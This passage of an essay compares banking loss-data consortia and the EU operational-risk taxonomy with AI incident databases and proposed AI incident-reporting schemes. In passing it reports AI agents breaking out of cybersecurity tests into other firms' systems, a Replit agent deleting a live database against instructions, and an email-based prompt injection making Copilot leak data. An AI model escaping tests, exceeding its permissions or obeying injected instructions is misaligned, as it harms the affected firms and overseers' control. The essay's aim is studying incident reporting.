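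The model is too pessimistic in treating the pool as unreliable if even one bank misreports, because a real bank can still learn a lot from a pool with a few missing losses. But the model shows why a consortium should find bad data quickly.

### Questions through an outside firm

ORX tests the data when they arrive and again before releasing them. If a record looks wrong, such as a €900 million loss from someone slipping on a wet floor, ORX tells the accounting firm PwC. PwC asks the bank and passes the answer back, so ORX can question a record without contacting the bank directly. An ORX committee then decides whether the data are good enough to publish. ORX also assesses how quickly members answer PwC, because one slow bank can delay the data for every member.

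Each member must have someone independent review its data once a year. A colleague from the credit department can do this instead of an auditor, if they have experience of categorising data.

ORX also limits the use of "Corporate Items", a business line for events at head office, such as misstated accounts. Staff could use this category to avoid naming the department at fault, so members must keep it below 10% of their events or gross loss. An AI incident database could set a similar limit on "other" or "unknown", but editors might then guess at categories to stay below it. It would be safer to review the records when their share reaches the limit.

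When the checks reveal a confusing rule, the committee can refer it to the working group that publishes clarifications for members, but only ORX's board can change the rules.

These checks are better at finding errors in the records than missing records. The Italian consortium DIPO goes further, according to Kiss and Homolya. Its staff know which bank sent each loss and compare the reports with other databases. Members also know that Italy's central bank sometimes requests data from DIPO, which gives them another reason to report properly. DIPO's members have less anonymity than ORX's rules aim for, but they trust the staff to keep their names from outsiders and from each other.

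### ORX today

In its first five years, ORX collected 63,554 events worth €21.8 billion from 36 institutions, according to *ORX report rounds up loss events for members*. ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data* (2026) draws on 79 banks and a database of 1,292,110 events, about twenty times as many, worth €674 billion. ORX now also admits insurers and asset managers, and has more than 140 member firms in total.

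The basic exchange has changed little. ORX's *Global Banking Loss Data Service* still collects data four times a year, checks its quality before release, and gives access only to members. Firms must be able to meet the reporting standards before joining, and they pay £47,250 a year plus a joining fee of £59,500. The latest standards, dated September 2025, add a new set of categories for events and causes, as well as flags for risks such as cyberattacks. ORX's *The power of a common language* reports that a new exchange platform, Agora, has completed its first round of submissions.

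Confidentiality limits what outsiders can learn from the data. Members can download individual losses, but *Estimating the correlation between operational risk loss categories over different time horizons* (2023) had to rely on industry totals published by ORX, without the date or size of any single loss. According to ORX's 2026 summary, the severity of technology failures nearly tripled in 2025. A researcher with only the summary cannot tell whether many failures became more expensive or one very large outage raised the average.

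### Losses that reach the newspapers

Banks can also buy databases that commercial vendors compile from public reports. These are closer to today's AI incident databases, and they contain a very different mix of losses. Guillen, Gustafsson and colleagues (2007), in *Using External Data in Operational Risk*, analysed one with 11,547 losses from organisations around the world. The Basel Committee's 2008 collection, in which banks reported their own losses of €20,000 or more, provides a rough comparison:

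| Event type | Share of publicly reported losses | Share of losses reported by banks |
|---|---|---|
| Clients, products and business practices | 57% | 18% |
| External fraud | 5% | 26% |
| Execution, delivery and process management | 0.6% | 31% |

Only 75 of the publicly reported losses were execution errors. Part of the difference comes from the size of the losses each database records. *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (2013) reports a minimum loss of $1 million for one such vendor's database, compared with €20,000 for ORX. The public database also wasn't limited to banks, and its label for the first category included some system failures.

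Guillen and colleagues tried to correct for losses that never became public. They asked eight senior risk managers at an international insurer how likely the public was to learn of losses of different types and sizes. The managers thought execution errors were the least likely to become known. Correcting for this raised the number of execution errors from 75 to about 400, but the other types also increased, so execution errors still made up only about 2% of the total. Most of the gap must have other explanations, such as the many errors below the database's minimum, unless the managers greatly overestimated how often the public learns of losses.

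In a simulation, the correction raised the annual loss that a company should expect to exceed only once in a thousand years. The increase ranged from 27% to 114%, depending on the statistical model. Guillen and colleagues admit that very little is known about how accurate such expert estimates are.

It would be harder to do the same for AI. The risk managers had seen routine losses inside their own company and could compare them with the vendor's database. The editors of an AI incident database have seen only the public cases, and most of the engineers who know about the other cases work for the companies involved.

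In *Op risk assessment hampered by lack of reliable data*, Carol Alexander, a professor at the University of Reading, argued that neither public data nor data pooled by consortia were reliable. Both also tend to omit losses at companies that have collapsed. ORX runs a separate news service that sorts publicly reported losses by ORX's own standards, so members can compare them with the pooled losses without mixing the two. If AI companies ever pool their incident data, they could use the same categories as a public database to allow the same comparison.

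### Why AI companies keep incidents to themselves

Sean McGregor, who founded AIID, had hoped that companies and governments would also collect and share incidents. Eight years after starting work on the database, he concluded in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) that this had not happened as he had hoped, and blamed liability law. Someone who sues over a faulty product has to show that it caused harm. An AI company that records exactly how its product harmed someone creates evidence for such a lawsuit, and a court can order the company to hand it over.

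Reporting incidents carries less legal risk for banks than for AI companies. A bank's loss record usually describes its own money or compensation it has already paid, so a claimant would learn little from it. The main exception is a pending lawsuit, which ORX lets members wait to report. An AI company's incident record may describe harm to someone who does not yet know about it. If the maker of Rebecca Green's transcription tool found false drug histories in 400 other patients' files, its report would amount to a list of 400 possible claimants.

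Companies collect complaints, bug reports and descriptions of flaws, which McGregor calls "incident analogues". He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This could make each company's products safer, but it would not help competitors avoid the same mistakes.

McGregor recommends that governments start by collecting AI security incidents, because they already have systems for sharing information about software vulnerabilities and companies object less. This seems politically realistic, but it would cover only incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, not Green's medical record, which involved no attack. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define terms for both security and safety incidents and set out steps toward federal reporting, beginning with voluntary measures.

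### Proposed exchanges and working ones

By late 2026 several organisations had drawn up plans for sharing AI incidents, but few of them had got beyond a document:

| Scheme | Who would report | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Shared AI Findings Exchange | Members of an industry alliance | Draft open for comment |
| CSIS's two-track database | To a federal standards agency | Proposal |
| White House reporting process | AI developers | An official assigned to design it |
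| Reporting to NIST, the NSA and CISA | Developers of advanced AI agents | Voluntary guidance published |

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) most closely resembles ORX. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 100 companies and other organisations, proposed SAFE after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems. The exchange would collect incidents, inform the organisations affected, look for common failures and publish recommendations. Members would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data, four business days to report an incident to the exchange, and 30 days to publish a preliminary report, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevented it.

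These deadlines are much shorter than ORX's quarterly cycle, which makes sense because a warning about a security flaw is most useful before someone else exploits it. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. If the four days had started then, the exchange would have received the report by 18 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI wrote to the Australian agency. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belongs to the alliance. Hugging Face is a member and helped draft the proposal, so the exchange would include a victim of the best-known incident but not the company whose agents caused it.

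The second proposal comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends a two-track incident database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. The database's main purpose would be to help insurers learn how often AI causes losses and how large those losses are. Its model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots and others can report problems in confidence. NASA runs that system, so people do not have to report their mistakes directly to the aviation regulator. PwC is a similar intermediary between the banks and ORX.

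*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the US government's own steps in October 2026. The White House task force told AI developers to report their incidents, and a few days later it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the reporting process. The next day, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published guidance on incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents.

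The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's limits or security measures, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. It also covers near misses, and asks developers to preserve logs, investigate root causes and write a report before restarting the system. It sets up channels for sharing this information with the three agencies, so companies can report voluntarily, but in early November Hoefer said the government was still building the reporting system.

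### What would make an AI company join

Banks joined ORX when regulators were about to demand pooled loss data for capital models, and no single bank had enough large losses of its own. Banks no longer need such models under Basel III, but they still share their data. ORX now lists capital modelling as one of five uses for the data; others include comparing a bank with its peers and developing scenarios. This suggests that a pool can outlast the rule that helped create it, but it is much weaker evidence that competitors will start one without such a rule.

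A leading AI developer's logs contain only the failures of its own models and test environments, so it can learn from other companies' incidents even if it thinks it has enough of its own. OpenAI and Anthropic both had agents that broke out of cybersecurity tests, and an early report from either would have given the other a reason to check its internet connections.

Insurers could give companies that use AI a reason to share their incidents by covering only those that do. CSIS notes that underwriters at Beazley already ask about AI governance before insuring a company. But more than 60 insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, and an insurer that does not cover AI losses has little reason to ask for data on them. Insurers also have limited influence over the largest developers. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, and Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement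 that it is paying from its own funds.

Legislators could instead make participation compulsory, but this does not guarantee honest reports. Argentina requires banks to take part in a loss database, and Kiss and Homolya cite concerns that banks there may respond by concealing losses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that few systems are designed both to help people learn from failures and to hold companies accountable, because the two goals often require opposite rules. A company will report less freely to an agency that can fine it. By contrast, pilots have little reason to hide collisions with wildlife, and one study estimated that 91% of those involving commercial aircraft in the United States were reported.

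Legislators could separate the two goals by protecting reports to an exchange from use in court, while leaving victims free to prove their case with other evidence. Companies might then put awkward facts in protected reports and nowhere else. The protection should therefore cover only the report, not the logs and emails it draws on.

Procurement is probably the best way to get large developers to join an exchange. In 2024, White House memoranda required government contractors to report serious AI incidents to federal agencies. A government could also buy only from developers that belong to an exchange and pass the exchange's annual checks. This would be simpler than a new law for the whole industry, and developers would become eligible for government contracts in return for their data. It would work less well if an agency depended on one developer's model and could not credibly threaten to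 stop buying it.

### Anonymity among a handful of developers

Even a developer that wants to share incident data may be unable to do so anonymously. When a member of a 79-bank pool reads about another member's loss, any of 78 banks could have reported it. In a pool of five AI developers, only four could have, and the description of the incident will often rule out some of them. The smallest loss data consortium that Kiss and Homolya knew of had eleven banks.

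Grouping countries into regions, as ORX does, would not help much to anonymise AI incidents. An exchange could describe the Hugging Face break-in as "an agent exceeded its permissions during testing", but an engineer would learn almost nothing from that. If the description had enough detail to be useful, anyone who followed the news would recognise the case.

Organisations that use AI are numerous enough to stay anonymous when they report errors. If 300 clinics pooled reports of errors by their transcription tools, nobody could easily tell which clinic had reported a false drug history. But the reports would have to name the tool so that clinics could learn which one to avoid. This would expose the tool's developer without its consent, which might give it a reason to forbid such reports in its contracts.

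For developers, confidentiality is more realistic than anonymity. The exchange's staff would know who sent each report, as DIPO's do, and the members would probably guess. They would promise not to tell anyone else, and the law would have to stop courts from overriding that promise. Knowing the sender would also make the data easier to check. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in examined OpenAI's own records, and an exchange could similarly hire a firm to inspect a sample of each member's logs every year. That firm would need far more access than PwC needs when it asks a bank about an unusual loss, because an agent's logs can contain customers' private data and the developer's trade secrets.

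## Revising a taxonomy without breaking the record

Banks now lose money in ways that the Basel Committee hardly considered when it drew up its list of loss categories. If the categories never change, analysts can compare 2026 with 2006, but new kinds of loss are scattered among categories designed for something else. If a bank adds a category for cyberattacks in 2020, its staff can find cyberattacks more easily, but a chart will show none before 2020, because the bank used to file them under fraud or system failures.

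### How banks left the Basel list

At first, banks dealt with this problem separately. In the *Journal of Operational Risk*, Carrivick, Bishop and colleagues describe how misconduct, cyberattacks and failures at suppliers grew in importance over about fifteen years. Banks' interest had also shifted from measuring capital to managing risk, so many of them moved away from the Basel event types and rewrote their categories. They had no common standard to adopt instead, which made it harder to compare one bank with another.

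ORX responded by combining the lists that sixty large financial firms were already using. It developed the resulting "reference taxonomy" with the consultancy Oliver Wyman and published it in 2019. The taxonomy has 16 top-level categories and 61 below them, according to Financial IT's *ORX Launches World First Industry-wide Risk Indicator Library* (2023). Banks can adopt such a list fairly easily because most of it is familiar, but it can include only risks that some of them already track.

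ORX was slower to change its own loss data, adding the new categories to its *Banking Operational Risk Reporting Standards* only in the latest version, six years after publishing them. Until then, a member that used the new categories internally would have had to convert its losses to the old ones before submitting them. In 2023 ORX also republished the taxonomy with guidance on a dozen topics, including AI and machine learning. Guidance can show members where to file a new kind of failure under the existing categories, which disturbs old totals less than adding a category would.

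The Basel Committee has not updated its list. *Tall order*, an article on Risk.net, described regulators as being in no rush to make banks classify losses the same way. The European Union eventually did, through a new banking law that required the EBA to write a taxonomy for banks above a certain size.

### Seven old types and 26 new categories

The EBA published its version of the taxonomy in August 2025 in *Draft regulatory technical standards on establishing a risk taxonomy on operational risk* (2025). It later objected to two of the European Commission's amendments, but Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA opinion on European Commission's amendments relating to the final draft RTS* (2026) shows that the dispute was about calculating capital. The European Commission adopted the taxonomy as law on 28 May in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026).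 It came into force on 23 September, according to A&O Shearman's *Final technical standards on operational risk calculation and reporting under CRR3* (2026).

The regulation keeps the seven Basel event types at Level 1 but replaces the 20 subdivisions at Level 2 with 26 categories:

| Event type | Basel subdivisions | EU categories | One of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | 2 | 3 | Bribery gets its own category |
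| External fraud | 2 | 4 | Fraud by clients is separate from fraud by others |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | 3 | 2 | Discrimination joins other employment disputes |
| Clients, products and business practices | 5 | 8 | Financial crime and privacy breaches get their own categories |
| Damage to physical assets | 1 | 2 | Natural disasters are separate from other events |
| Business disruption and system failures | 1 | 2 | Absent staff and closed offices are separate from failed systems |
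| Execution, delivery and process management | 6 | 5 | "Vendors and suppliers" becomes a flag |

The EBA built its list from the categories that most banks were already using. It adopted any category that belonged to only one event type, and split any that banks had linked to several until each part fitted just one. For example, the final list has three categories for data: stolen data under external fraud, breaches of confidentiality under clients and products, and badly kept data under execution.

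The EBA then used past loss data to merge categories whose losses were too few and too small to justify separate reporting. It kept some small categories that it considered strategically important or expected to grow. This was sensible, because a few years of low losses can make a category look unimportant, as happened with physical damage in the first Basel survey. The EBA also assigned event types to categories that banks had not linked to any, and moved some that banks had linked inconsistently.

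Under the EU rules, each loss goes into exactly one category, and none of the categories is "other". This forces banks to think about where a loss belongs, but it also removes a useful warning. When an "other" category keeps growing, the people who maintain the list can see that it is out of date. Without one, a bank has to put an entirely new kind of loss in the category that fits best, where people may not notice that it is new.

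The EBA kept the seven event types so that each would correspond to one Basel type. For the same reason, it rejected a request to widen the definition of "clients, products and business practices" to cover business practices that affect neither clients nor products, such as misleading shareholders. However, the definition in the adopted regulation mentions business practices.

The definition of "damage to physical assets" has changed even more. It now includes harm to people for which the bank is liable, and it counts pandemics as natural disasters. The disease outbreak in Hong Kong that Laycock describes would probably go there. A bank could also argue for putting it under business disruption, which has a new category for absent staff.

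The shared event types let analysts combine data recorded at different levels of detail. A&O Shearman's *EBA consults on RTS on operational risk management framework* reports a further proposal to let smaller banks use a less detailed taxonomy. Analysts could still add those banks' losses to other banks' losses at Level 1.

### Why cyberattacks became a flag

Besides choosing a category, a bank must add every flag that applies from the regulation's list of 15. Four are for business lines, and each loss needs at least one of them. The other 11 mark things such as a supplier's involvement, a cyberattack or a failure to plan for disruption.

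The cyber flag replaced a draft category because cyber losses can occur in several event types and categories. Here is how a bank would probably file three invented losses:

| Loss | Category | Flags, apart from business line |
|---|---|---|
| A hacker steals customers' data | Data theft and manipulation | Cyber |
| Attackers flood a payment system with traffic until it fails | Infrastructure and system failure | Cyber |
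| A cloud supplier's faulty update stops the payment system | Infrastructure and system failure | Technology other than cyber; third party |

An analyst can count the two system failures to find out how often systems fail, or the two cyber flags to find out how often attackers succeed. If cyber had been a category instead of a flag, the count of system failures would not have included the payment system that attackers brought down. ORX's new flags also cover climate, resilience and third-party risks.

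The EBA considered recording causes as well but decided that the categories and flags were detailed enough to reveal the main ones. This is only partly convincing, because the third-party flag shows that a supplier was involved in an outage but not whether the supplier skipped a test or the bank ordered the wrong service. ORX described causes separately in its *Cause and Impact Operational Risk Reference Taxonomy* (2020), published a year after its list of events.

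### Where European banks will record AI failures

None of the 15 flags covers AI, although WatersTechnology's *New EBA taxonomy could help integrate emerging op risks* reports that experts expect the flags to help banks track it. The regulation mentions AI only in the category "model methodology", which is for errors in a model's design, formulas or assumptions. An error caused by a model's AI component "could fall under the scope of model risk".

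The model risk flag is a poor substitute for an AI flag, because a search for it would miss many AI failures and return many losses that have nothing to do with AI. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) requires banks to use the flag in two categories, allows it in a third (data management) and prohibits it in the other 23. If a bank's chatbot gives customers bad advice and the bank files the loss under client mistreatment, it cannot add the flag. Nor can it add the flag if fraudsters use a deepfake to trick an accountant. But a wrong formula in a credit model with no AI in it gets the flag automatically.

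Each bank can add its own AI flag, but the banks' totals will not be comparable if one flags every loss in which someone used a chatbot and another flags only losses caused by faulty AI models.

### A fall in fraud that never happened

Adding categories to a taxonomy means deciding whether to reclassify old records. The EBA asked banks whether applying the Level 2 categories to the previous three years would be disproportionate, and accepted that it would be too much work. The regulation therefore lets banks choose whether to apply the new categories and flags to past losses, and only to those since the start of 2025. Banks must assign Level 1 event types back to the start of 2016, which the European Commission considers proportionate because these are "unchanged".

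The EU regulation keeps Basel's names for the event types but narrows the definition of internal fraud. Basel's definition includes acts meant to get round the law or company policy, while the EU's covers only acts "intended to defraud and misappropriate property". If employees knowingly process payments for a customer under sanctions but steal nothing, this is internal fraud by Basel's wording. The EU regulation normally puts it under clients, products and business practices, in the new category for financial crime.

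Now suppose that a bank has the same losses every year: 40 thefts and frauds by staff, 20 deliberate breaches of sanctions, and 140 other failures towards clients. It starts using the new definition in 2026 and leaves its old labels as they are:

| Event type | 2025, old definition | 2026, new definition | Apparent change | 2025, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | 60 | 40 | −33% | 40 |
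| Clients, products and business practices | 140 | 160 | +14% | 160 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 0% | 200 |

Nobody's behaviour has changed, but a manager looking at the chart might conclude that the bank's anti-fraud training had worked and that it should now train its sales staff. The size of the false trend depends on how carefully the bank followed the old definition. One respondent told the EBA that only a minority of its members distinguished deliberate from accidental breaches. A bank that had always filed both under clients and products would show no false trend.

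To correct the chart, the bank would have to reread its 60 internal fraud records for 2025. If that is too much work, it could reread a random 30. If ten of those turn out to be breaches of sanctions, about a third of the 60 belong in another category, and the comparable figure for 2025 is roughly 40. The bank could also label all its losses for 2026 under both definitions, which would show how much of the change came from the new wording.

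A computer can do part of this work using a table that links old categories to new ones. Basel had separate subdivisions for discrimination and employee relations, and the EU puts both under inadequate employment practice, so the table is enough to convert those records. But Basel's single "Systems" subdivision corresponds to two EU categories, so someone has to read each record to choose between them. ORX has mapped its taxonomy to the EBA's in both directions. It wrote in *EBA finalises new operational risk event taxonomy* (2025) that firms using its full list could "substantially derive" the EBA's categories, which suggests that some cases still need a decision.

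Mergers can distort the record too. If a bank cannot promptly classify an acquired bank's losses, the regulation lets it assume for up to two years that they follow the same distribution as its own. A bank with 30% of its losses in external fraud would assign 30% of the acquired losses to external fraud, even if the acquired bank had hardly any such losses. External fraud would then appear to fall once the acquired losses were classified correctly.

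### How AI databases have revised their categories

AI incident databases have far fewer records to convert, but their categories have changed more often. AIID keeps two versions of CSET's harm taxonomy, CSETv0 and CSETv1, as separate sets of labels. This is better than overwriting the old labels, because readers can see which definitions an annotator used. But the labels form a continuous series only if annotators apply the same version to both old and new incidents.

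MIT started with ten kinds of harm based on CSET's taxonomy and added three for its tracker: psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to tell what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. It rates every incident for all 13, so adding a new kind of harm doesn't have to reduce the count for an old one. If a chatbot persuades someone to hand over their savings and leaves them severely depressed, the case can count as both financial and psychological harm. In a taxonomy that allows only one category per incident, moving the case to a new psychological category would reduce the count of financial losses.

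Because a language model does the rating, MIT can also apply a new category to old incidents with little extra work, but the model cannot recover facts that the original reports left out. A journalist who covered a wrongful arrest in 2018 may not have asked how the suspect felt afterwards. MIT's lowest rating, "negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so it does not distinguish an unharmed victim from one nobody asked. If journalists now ask about distress more often, psychological harm will seem to rise even though MIT has rated every year's incidents the same way.

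*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer collection, limited mostly to AI agents and similar autonomous systems, with 487 records of events disclosed since 2022. Kumar and colleagues created it because the main fields of existing databases did not consistently record how an agent had failed. Each record has fields for who acted, how autonomous the system was, what tools it could use, how the event began and whether any safeguard stopped it.

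Two cases in the registry show why these fields are useful. In July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. A month earlier, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data. The registry records the Replit case as realised harm and the Copilot case as demonstrated, because no customer was known to have been harmed in the latter. With only a single label such as "agent failure", the registry would not have distinguished between them.

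Each record also has a permanent identifier that does not depend on its classification. Kumar and colleagues took this idea from software security, where one list numbers individual vulnerabilities and another describes types of weakness. If an editor later decides that a person rather than an agent caused an event, the editor can change the record's classification without changing its identifier, so researchers who cited the record can still find it.

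### Will anyone fill in the flags?

Keeping a stable set of main categories and using flags for everything else works only if people fill in the flags, which hardly any banks did in 2001. Banks also told the EBA that someone would have to examine each event by hand to apply most of its proposed environmental and social flags. The new flags are compulsory, which should help, but a missing flag may still mean that it does not apply or that nobody checked.

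Automatic flags avoid this problem but may add no information. The flag for legal risk from misconduct always applies to 11 of the EU's categories and never to the other 15, so anyone who knows the category already knows the flag. It also covers every error in model methodology, so a loss from an analyst's honest mistake in a formula counts as misconduct.

The EBA made several changes that should improve the remaining flags. It reduced five environmental, social and governance flags to one, plus a separate flag for greenwashing (misleading claims about sustainability). It dropped the flags for large and pending losses because banks would have had to keep updating them. Some banks objected that they could not tell whether climate change had caused a particular flood, so the EBA told them to flag all damage from extreme weather. Banks must also report major technology incidents under a separate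 EU law and keep those reports consistent with the cyber flag, so a supervisor can question a reported cyberattack that has no matching flag.

Making a field compulsory does not guarantee useful data. Kumar and colleagues require an entry about safeguards, but they left safeguard performance out of their statistics because their sources so rarely described it. They also excluded the size of financial losses. Their records do at least show explicitly that the information is missing. An AI database could likewise require "yes", "no" or "unknown" in every record for whether an agent acted without human approval.

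Even with these weaknesses, flags are safer than frequent changes to exclusive categories. If editors neglect a flag for AI agents, only the count of agent incidents becomes unreliable. If they instead add a main category for agents and apply it inconsistently, they also distort the totals for fraud, privacy breaches and every other category they moved incidents from.

This is an argument for choosing the main categories carefully, but AI databases don't have to keep their current ones for as long as banks have kept Basel's. The EBA had to consider banks with a decade of records, many of which only the banks' own staff could reread. AIID has fewer than 2,000 incidents, mostly based on public reports, so its editors could have a language model relabel all of them using better categories and check a sample by hand. They should do this soon, while the collection is small, and keep the old labels.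 Each label should include the version of the taxonomy and, if a model assigned it, the version of the model. If the database then lists 300 cases of psychological harm for 2025 in one edition and 350 in the next, readers can find out whether editors added 50 incidents or relabelled 50 they already had.

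## What incident data can and cannot measure

Suppose the editors of an AI incident database label every record consistently, and the number of recorded cases of psychological harm rises from 300 to 350 in a year. That increase alone doesn't show whether AI systems have become more harmful. The editors would need a different measure to find out, and most AI databases don't collect the data for it.

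| Measure | Question | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Count | How many events did people record? | A fixed rule for what counts as one event |
| Rate | How often do events happen for a given amount of use? | A count and an exposure measure that cover the same activities |
| Severity distribution | How common are events of each size? | The size of every event in the same unit, and the reporting threshold |
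| Worst-case forecast | How bad could an exceptionally bad year be? | Frequency, severity and enough large events to show how the largest ones behave |

A bank that makes 200 errors in a million payments knows its error count and its error rate, two per 10,000 payments. But if all 200 errors were small, the bank knows very little about how much a large one could cost.

### One percent of the events

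In the Basel Committee's first survey, the 284 losses above €1 million made up about 1% of the events but nearly three quarters of the total value lost.

In such a distribution, which statisticians call heavy-tailed, a few very large losses can greatly raise the average. Without its 39 largest losses, the survey's average loss would have been about €52,000 instead of €95,000. Most of the losses were below €10,000, so neither average describes a typical loss.

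The number of events and the total loss can move in opposite directions. The average failure towards a client cost €412,000, and the average system failure cost €15,000. A bank that had ten fewer system failures and one more failure towards a client would report fewer events but probably lose more money.

Harm from AI may well be heavy-tailed too. When Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many people were behind each chatbot incident, two entries outweighed all the others.

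### A loss that comes once in a thousand years

Under Basel II, a bank that used its own model had to estimate the annual loss that it would exceed only once in a thousand years (the 99.9% level). The rules, which the Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019) reproduces, required at least five years of the bank's own loss data, or three when it first adopted the method. Most banks went about it roughly like this:

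1. Fit a frequency distribution to the number of losses per year.
2. Fit a severity distribution to the sizes of the losses.
3. Simulate a year by drawing a number of losses from the first distribution and a size for each loss from the second, then add up the sizes.
4. Repeat this perhaps a million times and find the total that only 0.1% of the simulated years exceed.

Banks largely agreed on the first step. In the Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2009), 39 of 42 banks used the Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that happen at a steady average rate.

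The second step was much harder. A bank with 100 losses a year would have about 100,000 losses in a thousand years. When losses are heavy-tailed, a single huge loss usually accounts for most of the total in the worst of those years, so the bank has to estimate the size that only about one loss in 100,000 exceeds. With five years of data, it has to make that estimate from 500 losses.

A simplified example shows how much it has to guess. Suppose the bank records losses above €10,000, and that a fixed share p of the losses above any amount are also more than ten times that amount. In the 2001 survey, p was about 15%. The estimate is then:

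once-in-a-thousand-years loss ≈ €10,000 × 10^(−5 ÷ log₁₀ p)

The bank can estimate p by counting how many of its 500 losses exceed €100,000:

| Losses above €100,000 | Estimated p | Once-in-a-thousand-years loss |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12% | €2.7 billion |
| 75 | 15% | €12 billion |
| 90 | 18% | €52 billion |

If the true share is 15%, the bank has about a 95% chance of counting between 60 and 90 such losses. Luck alone could therefore make one estimate nearly twenty times as large as another. Using the exact size of every loss would narrow the range only to about €4–45 billion.

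Banks' real models were more elaborate, and many used distributions with thinner tails. The Committee relayed some criteria for choosing a distribution, including whether the method produced "a realistic capital estimate". That test is sensible when the alternative is an absurd answer, but it means modellers' expectations about the result influenced their choice.

### Why the Committee gave up on banks' models

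The Committee acknowledged in its rules that loss data could give unreliable estimates where tails were heavy and losses were few. In such cases, a bank could rely more on scenarios and on assessments of its controls. *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data*, by Cope, Mignola and colleagues, also examines whether the available data could support a 99.9% estimate at all.

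Because the rules left so much to judgement, banks' results were hard to compare. Of the 42 banks in the Committee's survey, 14 fitted a lognormal distribution to all their losses and seven fitted a Weibull, while 13 used a generalised Pareto distribution for the largest losses. These distributions can give similar estimates for ordinary losses but very different ones for losses that no bank has ever had. Only 32 of the banks used their own losses directly in the calculation. Scenarios contributed a median of 55% of capital, so at many banks the result depended more on experts' guesses than on the loss records.

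How a bank classified a loss could also change its capital requirement without changing its risk. Ames, Schuermann and Scott (2015), in *Bank Capital for Operational Risk*, describe how the same large loss could leave the requirement unchanged in one cell of the Basel grid and "blow up" the model in another. A fine for benchmark rigging might have little effect among a bank's other large client losses, but dominate an internal fraud cell that had held only small thefts.

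Ames and colleagues also object that the models mostly raised capital requirements. After a large loss, a bank usually repairs the weakness behind it, but the loss stays in the data and the repair has little effect on the model. Two of the three worked for the consultancy Oliver Wyman and the third advised the bank State Street, so they had ties to an industry that would benefit from lower requirements. Their point about instability is still convincing because it follows from the arithmetic.

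One of their proposals was to estimate a less extreme loss, such as one a bank would exceed once in twenty years, and multiply it by a factor set by regulators. That would make the results steadier, but regulators, like banks, have no thousand-year record of losses on which to base the factor.

In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed abolishing the models. Its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) gives their complexity and lack of comparability as the main reasons. The Committee made its final decision in December 2017. *Finalising Basel III* (2017) adds that some banks had held too little capital to cover their losses, and that models had trouble predicting fines for misconduct. Ames and colleagues report that American regulators' penalties on financial institutions rose from $31.3 billion in 2012 to $61.7 billion in 2014. A model based on smaller losses from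 earlier years would have had little chance of predicting this rise.

The replacement formula starts from what the FSI's *Operational risk standardised approach* (2019) calls "a progressive measure of income". It is much easier to check than the models. But Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope found in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach* (2016) that the version proposed that year did not respond properly when a bank's risk changed. All three knew the models' weaknesses well, having worked on the earlier paper about the pitfalls of loss data. Their criticisms of the models and the formula both seem right. The formula is stable partly because it ignores much of what makes one bank riskier than another.

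*Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA*, an article on Risk.net, reported that banks would reuse their operational risk models for Pillar 2, the part of the Basel rules under which supervisors assess each bank's own risks. A model can help a bank think about its risks even if it is too unreliable to set a legal minimum for capital.

Forecasting the worst AI incident from past ones would be harder still, because there are fewer records, the harms have no common unit, and developers replace their models every few months. Suppose a developer has run an agent a million times without a serious escape. If the true rate were three per million, the chance of seeing none would be about 5%, so the developer can be fairly confident that the rate is below that. But if it plans a billion runs next year, a rate just under three per million would mean nearly 3,000 serious escapes. Even this bound assumes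 that the runs are independent, the monitors miss nothing, and next year's agent behaves like this year's.

### One bank's loss at another bank's size

A bank that uses other banks' loss data also has to adjust for differences in size. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6.2 billion in the "London Whale" trading scandal. A bank a tenth of its size would have to estimate how much it could lose in a similar case. The Basel rules required banks to have a method for using other banks' losses and mentioned scaling as an option, but gave no formula.

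The estimate would be $620 million if losses were proportional to a bank's size, and $6.2 billion if a trader could lose as much at any bank. The loss at Barings, a fairly small bank, is a reason not to assume proportionality.

Estimates for large American banks in *AI and Operational Losses* (McLemore and Mihov, 2025) imply that a bank with ten times the assets of another has about six times as many losses, and that its average loss is about twice as large. If the London Whale loss followed this pattern, a bank with a tenth of JPMorgan's assets would have lost about $2.9 billion. But the pattern describes average losses, and an extreme loss may not follow it.

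For AI, the right exposure measure depends on how the harm happens. For random errors by a medical transcription tool, the number of notes transcribed is a reasonable measure. If faulty updates cause the errors, the number of updates affects how often this happens, and the number of clinics affects how many patients each faulty update harms. For agents that break out of tests, the number of runs, their length and the access each agent has all matter. A developer that published only its number of users would help with some of these calculations but mislead people about others, because the risk also depends on what people use the system for. For example, a million requests for recipes create less risk of medical harm than a thousand questions about overdoses.

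### AI staff and operational losses at 36 banks

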